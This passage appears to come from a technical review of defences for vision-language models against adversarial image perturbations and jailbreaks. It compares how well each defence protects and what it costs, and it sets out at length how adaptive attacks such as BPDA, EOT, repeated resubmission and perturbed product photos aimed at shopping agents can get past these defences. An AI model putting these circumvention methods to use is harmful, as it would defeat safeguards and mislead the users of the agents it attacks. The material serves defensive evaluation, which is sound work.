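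In Chen and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA-1.5 scored no higher under attack with DPS than with no defence. The attacks were of a different kind from those in four of Zhou and colleagues' six collections, which rely largely on written words, such as a false label added to a photograph. A crop can leave out a word because it sits in one place, but a perturbation covers the whole picture, so every crop contains part of it. Zhou and colleagues warn that DPS fails if cropping doesn't remove the attack.

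However, cropping can disrupt a perturbation without removing it, because it shifts the pixels off the grid they were computed for. Kadvil and colleagues used crops that kept 95% of the width and height, and had a language model merge the captions. This raised LLaVA's score under MF-ii from 0.268 to 0.716, almost the clean score. DPS stopped most CrossMPI attacks, which also cover the whole image, so the position of the attack can't be the only reason.

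How the tests count success probably also matters. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer refers to the attacker's target. If a picture of a dog carries a perturbation for "horse" and the defended model answers "bird", the defence counts as successful. Chen and colleagues counted any error as a success for the attack and scored the quality of the answers, so the same answer would count against the defence.

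The models differed too. Zhou and colleagues ran DPS on commercial models, while Chen and colleagues used models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. DPS needs a model that can weigh three partial answers against its own interpretation of an attacked image. Kadvil and colleagues left DPS out of their comparison because they think it depends on stronger models than the small ones they tested. Scoring the partial answers separately would show where DPS fails. If they are mostly right on LLaVA, the failure is in the final step, where the model weighs them.

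### Changing the question instead of the image

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A text-only language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes five paraphrases of the question and splits each into three simple questions, each about one visible fact such as an object's colour or position. The VLM answers all 15 from the original image. The language model then combines these into one answer per paraphrase, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

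Rewording the question can work if the perturbation depends on the question. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of attacks through the whole model but not of attacks on the encoder alone, so rewording should help less against encoder attacks.

At a budget of 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on attacked VQAv2 images from 44.5% to 75.4%, and its accuracy on clean images from 86.2% to 87.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 78.7% under attack and fell from 88.6% to 87.9% on clean images.

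Xu and colleagues also tested variants that skip the splitting and need less compute. The table shows the number of calls with five paraphrases, the time per image with LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on attacked VQAv2 images.

| Variant | VLM calls | Text-only calls | Seconds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 47.2% |
| Paraphrase and vote | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 58.4% |
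| One joint review of the answers | 5 | 2 | 6.0 | 61.2% |
| Separate review of each answer | 5 | 6 | 10.5 | 65.2% |
| Full PDA | 15 | 22 | 15.5 | 75.4% |

The figure for full PDA comes from the main test, where the undefended model scored 44.5%. Rewording alone appears to help little, since SemanticSmooth, an older method that votes over ten paraphrases, reached only 45.2% in that test. Even PDA's lightest variant changes the wording more freely, for example from "jeans or t-shirt" to "lower-body wear or upper-body wear".

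Part of PDA's gain comes from splitting the question, which improves answers even when the image hasn't been attacked. On ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects, PDA raised accuracy by 32 points on attacked images and by 13 points on clean ones.

The attack also seems to have been fairly mild. At 8/255, the undefended model still answered 39% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tests LLaVA-1.5 fell to 30% at half that budget. In Xu and colleagues' comparison at 2/255, JPEG compression reached 68% and random changes to the image reached 70%, both without extra questions. PDA reached 75%, or 80% when combined with the random changes. For most users, a quick image operation would be the better first step, and PDA could be added where a few more points justify the time.

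### VALD checks before it recovers

All these defences do their full work on every image. VALD, which Kadvil and colleagues introduced, tries to pass clean images through almost untouched:

1. Make ten altered copies with light crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression.
2. Run the original and the copies through the vision encoder in one batch, and average the similarity between the original's vectors and each copy's.
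3. If the average is above a threshold $\tau$, answer from the original image as usual.
4. Otherwise, have the VLM answer from the original and all ten copies, and compare the answers.
5. If the answers disagree too much, have a larger language model merge them into one.

The check relies on perturbations being fragile. Light compression barely changes the encoder's output for a clean photograph, but may shift its output for an attacked one back towards the image's true content. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 5% of clean images fall below it, which requires no examples of attacks.

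Step 4 converts the answers into sentence vectors and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair. Dividing each row by its sum gives a distribution $Q_i$, which describes how answer $i$ relates to all the others. The difference between two answers is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

It is near zero if both relate to the rest in the same way, and large if one is an outlier. If even one value exceeds a second threshold, the answers go to the language model.

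The table shows detection rates for three attacks (MF-ii, MixAttack and M-Attack), false alarms on clean images, and caption scores.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99.1–99.8% | 99.7–99.9% | 91.2–98.7% |
| False alarms | 4.0% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Clean, no defence | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Clean, VALD | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.268–0.440 | 0.217–0.305 | 0.484–0.565 |
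| Attacked, VALD | 0.673–0.716 | 0.655–0.709 | 0.689–0.711 |

The lower detection rate on Qwen3-VL does little harm. Running the recovery on every attacked image improved its scores by at most 0.002, so the undetected attacks had probably barely changed the captions.

An image that passes the first check needs one VLM answer and takes 1.9 seconds, 0.1 seconds more than with no defence. A flagged image needs 11 more VLM answers, which take 18.0 seconds, then 0.2 seconds for the comparison and 2.8 seconds for the merger. Comparing the answers saves very little time, because it clears only about 1% of clean images and happens after most of the recovery time has passed.

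### MirrorCheck draws the caption

MirrorCheck, the detector by Fares and colleagues, tests whether the VLM's caption matches the image. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the caption, and CLIP encoders compare it with the original. If the attack has made the VLM describe a different scene, the two images differ. With one encoder, the average similarity for BLIP-2 was 0.729 on clean images and about 0.50 under a targeted transfer attack. The gap was narrower for MiniGPT-4, with 0.651 on clean images and 0.568 under attack.

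Each check takes one VLM answer, one generated picture and two runs of each encoder, with up to ten encoders. The detector can pick its generator and encoders at random and add slight noise to the encoders' weights, to make it harder to predict. Its accuracy on attacks against VLMs and classifiers ranged from 65% to 99%. For LLaVA it was 73% to 85%, depending on the number of encoders and the noise.

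Fares and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finding this threshold requires examples of attacks, which setting VALD's does not, and the best value changes with the generator and encoders.

Some attacks would be hard for this method to detect whatever the threshold. A caption that gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat still produces a similar street scene, and an endless answer may begin with a good description. An answer such as "yes" or a phone number gives the generator almost nothing to draw.

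### Nearly every flagged image is clean

Let $\pi$ be the share of attacked images, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The defence flags a share

$$f = \pi d + (1-\pi)a$$

of all images. If $c$ is the cost of an ordinary answer with the check and $R$ the extra cost of recovery, the expected cost per image is

$$c + fR.$$

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, one in 1,000 is attacked, and the check catches every attack but also flags 5% of clean images.

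| | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 100 | 4,995 |
| Passed | 0 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,095 flagged images, 98% are clean. With VALD's times of 1.9 seconds for $c$ and 21.0 for $R$, the expected time per image is 1.9 + 0.05095 × 21.0, or about 2.97 seconds. That is 65% more than with no defence, but far less than the 22.9 seconds needed to run recovery on every image. Recovery takes nearly 30 hours in total, and all but about 35 minutes of that is spent on clean images, so the average time would hardly change if the attacks stopped.

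Kadvil and colleagues assume more attacks, so their own figures look better. With 5% of images attacked, 56% to 57% of the flagged images were real attacks, and the average time was 3.8 seconds. If only one image in 1,000 were attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the flagged images to be real attacks.

The same arithmetic is a problem for MirrorCheck's rule for choosing a threshold, which weights a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms equally. Here, an extra point of detection catches one more attack, while an extra point of false alarms flags 999 more clean images. If the 84.5% accuracy on LLaVA meant equal error rates on clean and attacked images, MirrorCheck would flag about 180 clean images for every attack it caught.

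A service that rejected flagged images would turn away about 50 honest users for every attacker, even with VALD's check. Running recovery on flagged images instead of rejecting them makes a false alarm much less harmful. When Kadvil and colleagues ran recovery on every clean image, LLaVA's caption score improved slightly, from 0.722 to 0.733, perhaps because several descriptions together are more reliable than one.

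The tests covered only captions, though, and the merger is instructed to leave out objects that appear in only one answer. This suits a description of a street, but it would drop a small printed number that is legible in only one view. Thresholds set on COCO photographs also led to more false alarms on clean images from another photo collection, and they might lead to many more on scanned documents, because blur and compression degrade fine print. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the average time would be about 12.4 seconds.

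### When all the views repeat the same mistake

Voting and merging remove errors that differ from view to view, but not an error that most views share. Kadvil and colleagues added strong noise to a photograph of two parked motorcycles. LLaVA reported three motorcycles for most of the altered copies, possibly because the edge of a car was visible on the left. The language model kept the more common number and attributed the answers of "two" to cropping.

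An attacker can cause shared errors on purpose. M-Attack, which transfers from other models, includes random crops in its optimisation. When Kadvil and colleagues made the copies only by cropping, LLaVA scored 0.359 against M-Attack, almost the same as its 0.360 without a defence. The mixture of alterations raised the score to 0.673. Blur alone reached 0.707, because the cropped copies in the mixture still carried the attack into the merger.

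More copies help only up to a point. The score under M-Attack rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that once enough captions contain the same error, the language model no longer treats it as an outlier.

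## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

M-Attack still worked on cropped images because its optimisation included crops. An attacker can try to optimise against any input-side defence in the same way, but most results so far come from attacks that ignored the defence. In the few tests with attacks adapted to the defence, JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their protection, and SmoothShift lost part of it. Diffusion purifiers kept more, though a better attack might have lowered their scores further. SIGN withstood an attack by its own designers, but that attack may have failed because of a poor gradient rather than a good defence.

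### How a defence can hide the gradient

PGD moves each pixel in the direction given by the gradient. A defence adds a step between the pixels and the model. If that step has no useful gradient, PGD may not find a harmful perturbation even if one exists.

Bit-depth reduction to eight levels, for example, rounds pixel values of 120 and 121 to the same level, 109. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising 120 to 128, which a budget of 8/255 permits, takes it past the halfway point between two levels, and the model receives 146 instead of 109.

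Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three forms of it, and all three can occur in defences for VLMs:

- Shattered gradients come from steps that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable, such as the rounding in JPEG.
- Stochastic gradients come from random steps, such as SmoothShift's movements, which give a different gradient each time.
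- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from long chains of network evaluations, such as a purifier with 200 denoising steps.

Researchers test defences with shattered gradients using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence $g$ to get the model's output, but uses a smooth substitute for $g$ when computing the gradient. Most defences return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged, as a blog post on the paper, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), explains:

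$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z, y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at 109 and applies it to 120. If a higher value would increase the loss, repeated steps raise the pixel to 128.

For random defences, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works on average over the defence's random choices $t$:

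$$\max_{|d_i| \le e}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x+d), y)\big]$$

The attacker averages the gradients from several random draws at each step. The attacker can also combine BPDA and EOT when a defence is both random and non-differentiable.

### The precedent of pixel deflection

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

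Pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues described in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), resembles SIGN. They observed that attackers can easily get around a differentiable defence by computing gradients through it, so they made theirs non-differentiable. It replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then denoises the image. According to *CAG* (2019), a paper on an attack generator, pixels are less likely to be replaced where an activation map for the classifier's five most likely labels indicates an object.

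Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated the defence using only existing techniques. With BPDA, they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Their attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded 97% of the time, counting a success only if the classifier gave that label in nine out of ten runs.

They also tested a neural network trained to denoise images, from the same conference. Pixel deflection had failed despite being hard to differentiate, but this denoiser was fully differentiable, so ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

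SIGN shares pixel deflection's basic idea but differs in several details:

| | Pixel deflection | SIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pixels | Random, mostly away from the object | Highest combined score |
| Map that guides the choice | Depends on the image and the predicted labels | Same for every image of a given size |
| New value | A random neighbour | Mean of unselected neighbours |
| Rest of the image | Denoised | Unchanged |
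| Protected model | Classifier | VLM |

### Is SIGN harder to attack?

Zhang and colleagues, who designed SIGN, argue that it is hard to optimise against because the pixels it replaces depend on the image. An attacker would have to make the model fail even as the selection changes and SIGN repairs the selected pixels. They tried including SIGN in two existing attacks, RECITE and CroPA++, but the optimisation was unstable, the loss fell little, and the attacks didn't consistently produce images that worked. They conclude that a successful attack would probably need a new method rather than a routine extension of existing ones.

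SIGN's choice of pixels depends on the image but involves no randomness, so an attacker who knows its settings can run it on any candidate image and see exactly which pixels it replaces. The attacker can also compute a close copy of the prior by running as few as 10 images through the public encoder.

SIGN is also easy to differentiate as long as its selection stays the same. Call the selected pixels $M$. Each output pixel is then either a copy of an input pixel or an average of its neighbours, so SIGN is just multiplication by a matrix that depends on $M$:

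$$\hat{x} = A_M x'$$

The attacker can compute the gradient through this matrix exactly. SIGN copies 99.5% of the pixels unchanged, so even BPDA's simplest substitute, the identity function, is correct for nearly all of them.

Each attack step can change $M$ and make the loss jump, which is the harder problem. The budget limits these changes. A perturbation of 8/255 is too small to move the pixels of a thin black line far down the ranking, although it may alter which of them SIGN picks. In a smooth picture, many pixels have similar scores, so the selection may change at almost every step. This may explain the instability that Zhang and colleagues saw. An attacker could reduce this instability by averaging over many small random replacements, as in EOT, without tracking SIGN's exact selection.

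Two checks would show whether the attack or the defence was responsible for the failure. The first is to compare the adaptive attack with the defence-unaware one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 14% of defence-unaware attacks got past SIGN. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the defence-unaware attack, so a success rate below 14% would mean that the adaptive attack was badly optimised. The second check is to raise the perturbation budget. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture, so the success rate should approach 100%. Zhang and colleagues report neither a success rate for their adaptive attacks nor results at larger budgets.

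Pixel deflection's failure doesn't prove that SIGN would fail. Making a VLM write a particular text can be harder than changing a classifier's label, and the SIGN paper reports a few unsuccessful attempts to break the defence. But the paper's explanation of why SIGN should hold is close to the one that proved wrong for pixel deflection, and those few attempts are weak evidence that it is right for SIGN.

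### JPEG works best when the attacker doesn't expect it

Lin and colleagues cite a test of JPEG compression against PRAC, the attack that steers shopping agents towards one product. Without a defence, PRAC succeeded 93.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the success rate to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised the perturbation through JPEG, the rate rose to 53.3%, reversing about 44% of the drop.

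An attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression setting. Lin and colleagues attacked 126 TextVQA images at a budget of 8/255. Their first set of attacks included one optimised to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. They then added another that covered qualities from 10 to 95, where lower quality means coarser rounding. The table shows the model's accuracy against the most damaging attack on each image.

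| JPEG quality used by the defence | First set | With the wider-range attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% |

Stronger compression seemed to protect better partly because it was tested against an attack made for weaker compression. The wider-range attack made almost no difference at quality 50, which is close to the range the first set already covered. But accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was still far above the undefended model's 22.8%, so an attacker who prepares for many qualities doesn't remove all of the protection.

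Lin and colleagues also estimated how much of each perturbation JPEG's rounding would undo. The estimate correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shop pages), so a defender can't tell from it alone how well JPEG will protect a particular image.

### Purifiers keep more, at least so far

Lin and colleagues ran a full adaptive attack on their shop pages at the visible budget of 64/255. For each page, they started from a perturbation made without knowledge of the defence and optimised it through the defence for 60 steps. They used BPDA for JPEG and averaged over two noise draws per step for the random defences. They made two new perturbations this way, one that could vary from pixel to pixel and one that was smooth. The adaptive score counts the most damaging of these two and the original.

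| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, defence-unaware attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | 95% interval, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7–16.7% |
| Random noise of 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0–20.0% |
| DC, 4 steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| DC, 4 steps, stronger setting | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
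| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0–50.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.0–25.0% |

With JPEG or added noise, the agent does worse than the 20% it would get by guessing, because the attack steers it towards one particular wrong product. With four-step DC, the agent still chooses correctly on more than half the pages, although DC loses 30 points.

The stronger DC setting adds more noise outside the region that draws the model's attention. It lowers accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the normal setting. The extra noise doesn't seem to justify that loss against defence-unaware attacks, where it raises accuracy by less than 2 points, but it raises accuracy by 23 points against the adaptive attack. The earlier finding that a fixed noise level of about 0.2 is enough therefore applies only when the attacker doesn't know about the purifier.

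All the adaptive figures are upper bounds on the accuracy that a defence can guarantee, because a better attack can only lower them. The JPEG figures can't fall much further, but the purifier figures may fall a lot, because purifiers are hard to attack well. The attacker has to compute the gradient through every denoising step, while the noise changes from one optimisation step to the next. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* had already used stronger attacks to show that diffusion purifiers protect classifiers less than previously reported.

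Lin and colleagues' checks suggest that their attack hadn't always reached full strength. When they extended it from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% with the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95.0% with DC. Using eight noise draws per step instead of two changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so the attack apparently needed more steps rather than more averaging.

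The small drop for DC offers only limited reassurance. DC started the check at 97.5%, far above its 57.5% in the main test, so the check probably covered only one of the perturbations that the main test combines, and not the most damaging one.

Another check varied the perturbation budget on 10 pages. DC kept 70% to 75% accuracy at budgets from 8/255 to 24/255, and 30% at 128/255. A larger budget eventually helps the attack, as it should if the attack's gradients are useful. But 10 pages are too few to rule out a weak attack at smaller budgets.

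The attack targeted DC with four denoising steps, whereas the official version uses 200. Computing a gradient through 200 network evaluations takes far more computation, and numerical errors can build up. If the 200-step version held up better in such a test, the reason might be that it is harder to attack accurately.

### SmoothShift loses part of its protection

Chen and colleagues first examined whether an attacker needs to know the exact shift SmoothShift applies to the image. They optimised perturbations for one cyclic shift and tested them with others. The attacks worked best when the test shift matched the one they were optimised for, and were generally weaker when it differed. Knowing how SmoothShift works therefore helps an attacker less than knowing which random shift it uses.

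An attacker can compensate by using EOT to find one perturbation that works for many random draws. Chen and colleagues tried this on TextVQA, drawing new filters and movements each time they evaluated the loss. They computed exact gradients wherever possible and used an approximation only for one filter's choice of which neighbours to average. BPDA's simplest substitute would be a poor choice here because it relies on the defence leaving the image almost unchanged. After a 3-pixel shift, it would assign each gradient to a pixel three places away from the correct one.

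The attack partly circumvented SmoothShift. Accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues averaged over more draws, up to 20, but it stayed above that of the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255. On TextVQA at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 10.92% without a defence and 42.42% with SmoothShift when the attacker ignored the defence, so SmoothShift could lose most of that gain and still beat the undefended model. Because accuracy generally fell with more draws, an attacker with more computing power might reduce it further.

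The test also kept one random setting per image for all five rounds of the attack. A deployed version would normally draw a new setting each time someone submits the image. Redrawing makes the defence less predictable but gives an attacker another chance with every attempt.

### Does randomness help?

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can. Suppose a random defence handles an attacked image correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt. The probability that it does so $N$ times in a row is

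$$p^N.$$

For $p$ = 0.9, this is 35% after 10 attempts and 12% after 20. A deterministic defence gives the same result every time, so resubmitting an image gains the attacker nothing. Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier that votes over noisy copies of an image. Under repeated attempts, the classifier was less accurate with new noise each time than with the same noise reused, even with 100 copies per vote. Using more copies reduces the problem because it makes the vote more consistent.

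They also used PGD to attack three defences on small images from ten categories, once with new noise each time and once with fixed noise. Voting over noisy copies was about equally robust in both cases when it used roughly five or more copies. A method that refines images with an energy-based model also performed almost identically in both. But DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with new noise and only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the fully random version.

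Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from denoising, but a loss of 21 points is hard to dismiss. According to Lin and colleagues, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that randomness is the main source of the protection. The result with three patterns may point to a third explanation. Keeping the patterns secret offers little protection, because an attacker who knew all three could average over them, but the changing noise may have disrupted PGD. If so, a better attack would lower the 88%.

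For moving the image, however, randomness is essential. Let $T$ be a cyclic shift that the attacker knows. A shift only rearranges pixels, so

$$T(x+d) = Tx + Td.$$

An attacker who knows the shift in advance can compute a perturbation for the shifted picture $Tx$ and move that perturbation back by the same distance. The defence's shift then returns it to the right position, and it stays within the same budget, so the defence gives practically no protection. Deriving the shift from the image and a secret key would make it useless to resubmit the same file, but changing one pixel by one level could produce a new shift.

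Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate, so Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version too. The evaluator can then run a check that needs no gradients: pick a few directions in which to change the image, try a grid of combinations within the budget, and compare the result with what PGD finds in the same small space. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence whose gradients are misleading. The grid search succeeded on 95% of the images that at least one method could attack, while a single run of PGD succeeded on 63%. On an undefended model, a single run of PGD succeeded on 92%.

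SIGN is already deterministic, so this check would suit it. The grid's axes could be the directions of two perturbations that fool the undefended model. With 51 positions along each axis, the evaluator would run SIGN and the VLM on 2,601 versions of an image. If any of these fooled the model after the adaptive attack had failed, the evaluator would know that the attack's gradients were at fault.

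### Who would know the defence?

An operator can keep its defence secret, but attackers can easily guess a plug-and-play method with public code. They can also prepare for several defences at once, as Lin and colleagues did when they hardened perturbations for websites. Lin and colleagues had no access to the defence in any of those attacks, so attackers do not divide sharply into defence-unaware and informed.

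A dishonest seller could plausibly know a good deal about a shopping agent and its defences. If the agent uses an open model, the seller can download it, add the likely defences and optimise a product photograph against them. Attacking a purifier takes more computation than attacking JPEG, but still not much for a seller. Four-step DC takes about a second to purify a shop page. If computing the gradient takes another two seconds, an attack of 60 steps with two draws each would spend about six minutes on the purifier.

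In other ways, Lin and colleagues' adaptive test makes the seller's attack easier than it would be in practice. It optimises the perturbation for the exact page on which it measures success, with the same competing products in the same places. A real seller would need a perturbation that works on many pages. It would also have to survive the website's rescaling and compression, which the test leaves out. A real seller might therefore do less damage than in the test, unless the attack on the purifier was itself too weak.

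An attacker who plants an image on a public website knows less about the target. Models with different defences may read the image, so the attacker can't optimise it closely for any one of them. Results for defence-unaware attacks are a better guide in this case, provided the tests include perturbations designed to survive ordinary image processing.

A user attempting a jailbreak can see each answer and resubmit the image, so a random defence is more likely to fail at least once as the attempts add up. Even if SmoothShift or a purifier stopped 90% of attempts on a given image, ten attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting how often one user can submit nearly identical images might help more than adding another random transformation.

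## How do protection, image change and running time trade off?

Papers on input-side defences usually report how many attacks the defence stops, how much of the image it changes and how long it takes. For SIGN, the reported figures are over 87% of attacks, 0.5% of the pixels and 0.16 seconds. All three depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so a ranking across papers can easily be wrong.

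### The same defence can stop every attack or lose half its score

A defence success rate includes attacks that would have failed anyway. In one of their tests of SIGN, Zhang and colleagues found that 30% of attacks failed without a defence and 86% failed with it. If $U$ is the share that fails without the defence and $D$ the share that fails with it, the defence stops

$$\frac{D-U}{1-U}$$

of the attacks that would have worked, assuming that it never helps an attack. For SIGN this is 56/70, or 80%. AMIA's designers report a higher rate of about 91% on two collections of perturbed images, but about 52% of those attacks failed without a defence. By the same formula, AMIA stopped 81% of the working attacks, so its 5-point lead shrinks to about one. The models and attacks also differed, so even the corrected figures don't show which defence is better.

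The attacker's goal can matter more than the starting rate. In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP's vision encoder to resist attacks, put it into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the model at a budget of 4/255. All 100 attacks meant to produce one of five fixed texts, such as a false medical diagnosis, failed. Attacks meant to cause any wrong answer cut the model's TextVQA score from 35.5 to 17.6. With FARE, an older retrained encoder, 3 of the 100 fixed-text attacks succeeded, and attacks meant to cause any wrong answer cut the score from 31.9 to 9.1. Testing only fixed-text attacks would make the two encoders look almost equal and almost perfect.

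### When a safety prompt changes the verdict

Someone also has to decide whether an attack worked, and the defence itself can distort that decision. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found this problem in their own earlier results. They had compared simplified versions of three published defences, alone and in combination, on eight InternVL and Qwen-VL models:

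- a fixed prompt, modelled on AdaShield, that tells the model to refuse harmful requests
- a prompt, modelled on RapGuard, that makes the model reason about whether the request is safe before it answers
- a majority vote over five noisy copies of the image, modelled on SmoothVLM

Their scoring program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any term from a list that included "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". A model that reasons about harm tends to use these words before answering normally. The program flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions as refusals. A language model's review of a large share of the answers found about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of the usable answers. About 90% of the false flags came from configurations with the reasoning prompt.

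The second count isn't precise either, because the judge rarely marked the same answers as refusals when it labelled them twice. But the first count could be right only if the judge had missed nearly all the refusals.

The same word list inflates protection scores, because the program counts refusals as safe. The table shows the percentage of answers the program counted as safe on FigStep, a set of 500 images with harmful instructions written in them.

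| Model | No defence | Fixed prompt | Reasoning prompt | Noise vote | Both prompts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Adding the noise vote to the two prompts changes these scores by at most 0.2 points. In a separate timing test, the vote alone multiplied processing time by 5.45 to 12.76. The two prompts together raised the score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test collection, but part of that rise may come from vocabulary rather than safer behaviour. The program also counted empty answers as safe. Three of the Qwen models had returned only empty answers to harmless questions in the same prompt format, so empty answers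 may account for some of their high scores.

In a sample of 246 answers to harmful requests, the program labelled 72 as harmful and the judge labelled 43, with only 30 labelled harmful by both. Nutfullin and colleagues didn't choose the sample at random, so we can't use these figures to correct the scores above.

This comparison also can't rank the defences against hidden perturbations. Nutfullin and colleagues withdrew their PGD results and three of their seven test collections because the programs hadn't run the intended attacks. One program drew a random rectangle instead of an optimised sticker. Of the four remaining collections, three contain only text.

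A keyword count would probably overstate the protection that AMIA and the jailbreak version of DPS provide, because both add safety instructions to the prompt. Defences that change only the image are less exposed to this error, since they add no safety vocabulary.

### Pixel counts say little about lost detail

SIGN replaces 0.5% of the pixels, while AMIA blacks out 18.75% of the image. Zhang and colleagues describe this difference as a 97% reduction in modification, but the figure doesn't account for how much each pixel changes or whether the model needed that pixel.

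Bit-depth reduction and F3, for example, both change nearly every pixel, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, bit-depth reduction lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on clean TextVQA images by 0.6 points and F3 lowered it by 17.0. Changing only a few pixels could also remove text. A printed character 12 pixels high with strokes one pixel wide may cover only about 30 pixels, so a defence that changed 564 pixels, SIGN's allowance for a LLaVA-1.5 image, could erase nearly 20 such characters if it made all its changes there. SIGN's limit on neighbouring replacements prevents this, but a user couldn't know that from the percentage of pixels changed alone.

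The average size of the pixel changes can also be large when the picture looks much the same. If a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every colour value by 255, the maximum, but it still shows the same stripes. Chen and colleagues tested cyclic shifts, which also moved every pixel but changed clean accuracy comparatively little.

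Comparing defences at the same pixel count can also bias the result. Zhang and colleagues limited the median filter to 0.5% of pixels to match SIGN, but it might protect better over the whole image without losing much on photographs. They acknowledge that they can't perfectly equalise the strength of such different methods.

The similarity between the encoder's vectors before and after the defence is a better check, because it measures how much the language model's input changes. Researchers should report the least similar patches as well as the mean. However, this check unfairly penalises defences that move the image. Shifting the image by one patch width moves each patch's contents to the next position, so comparing the vectors position by position shows large differences even if the content is intact.

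Scores on text-reading questions avoid both problems because they count the correct answers lost because of the defence. They also reveal losses that scores on general questions miss. On Qwen3.5-4B, AOM lowered the clean score by 7.5 points on TextVQA and 3.5 on VQAv2, and total variation minimisation lowered it by 2.7 and 1.3 points respectively. SIGN's tests include no text-reading questions.

### What a time of 0.16 seconds leaves out

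The table shows how many seconds each defence takes per image, according to Zhang and colleagues. The times are averages over six models, except in the third column, which gives the longest time. ECSO checks the model's answer and, if it finds a risk, has the model answer again without the image.

| Defence | Harmful answer | Harmful answer, longest | Endless repetition | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
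| Median filter | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SIGN | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| DnLUT | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| AMIA | 4.45 | 32.67 | 2.37 | 2.21 |
| ECSO | 20.96 | 107.57 | 43.53 | 0.70 |

The times exclude generating the model's final answer, which usually takes longer than a simple image operation. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) reports about 3.5 seconds per query without a defence. The median filter would add about 2% to that time, SIGN 5% and DnLUT 10%. SIGN takes almost three times as long as the median filter, but few users would notice the extra tenth of a second.

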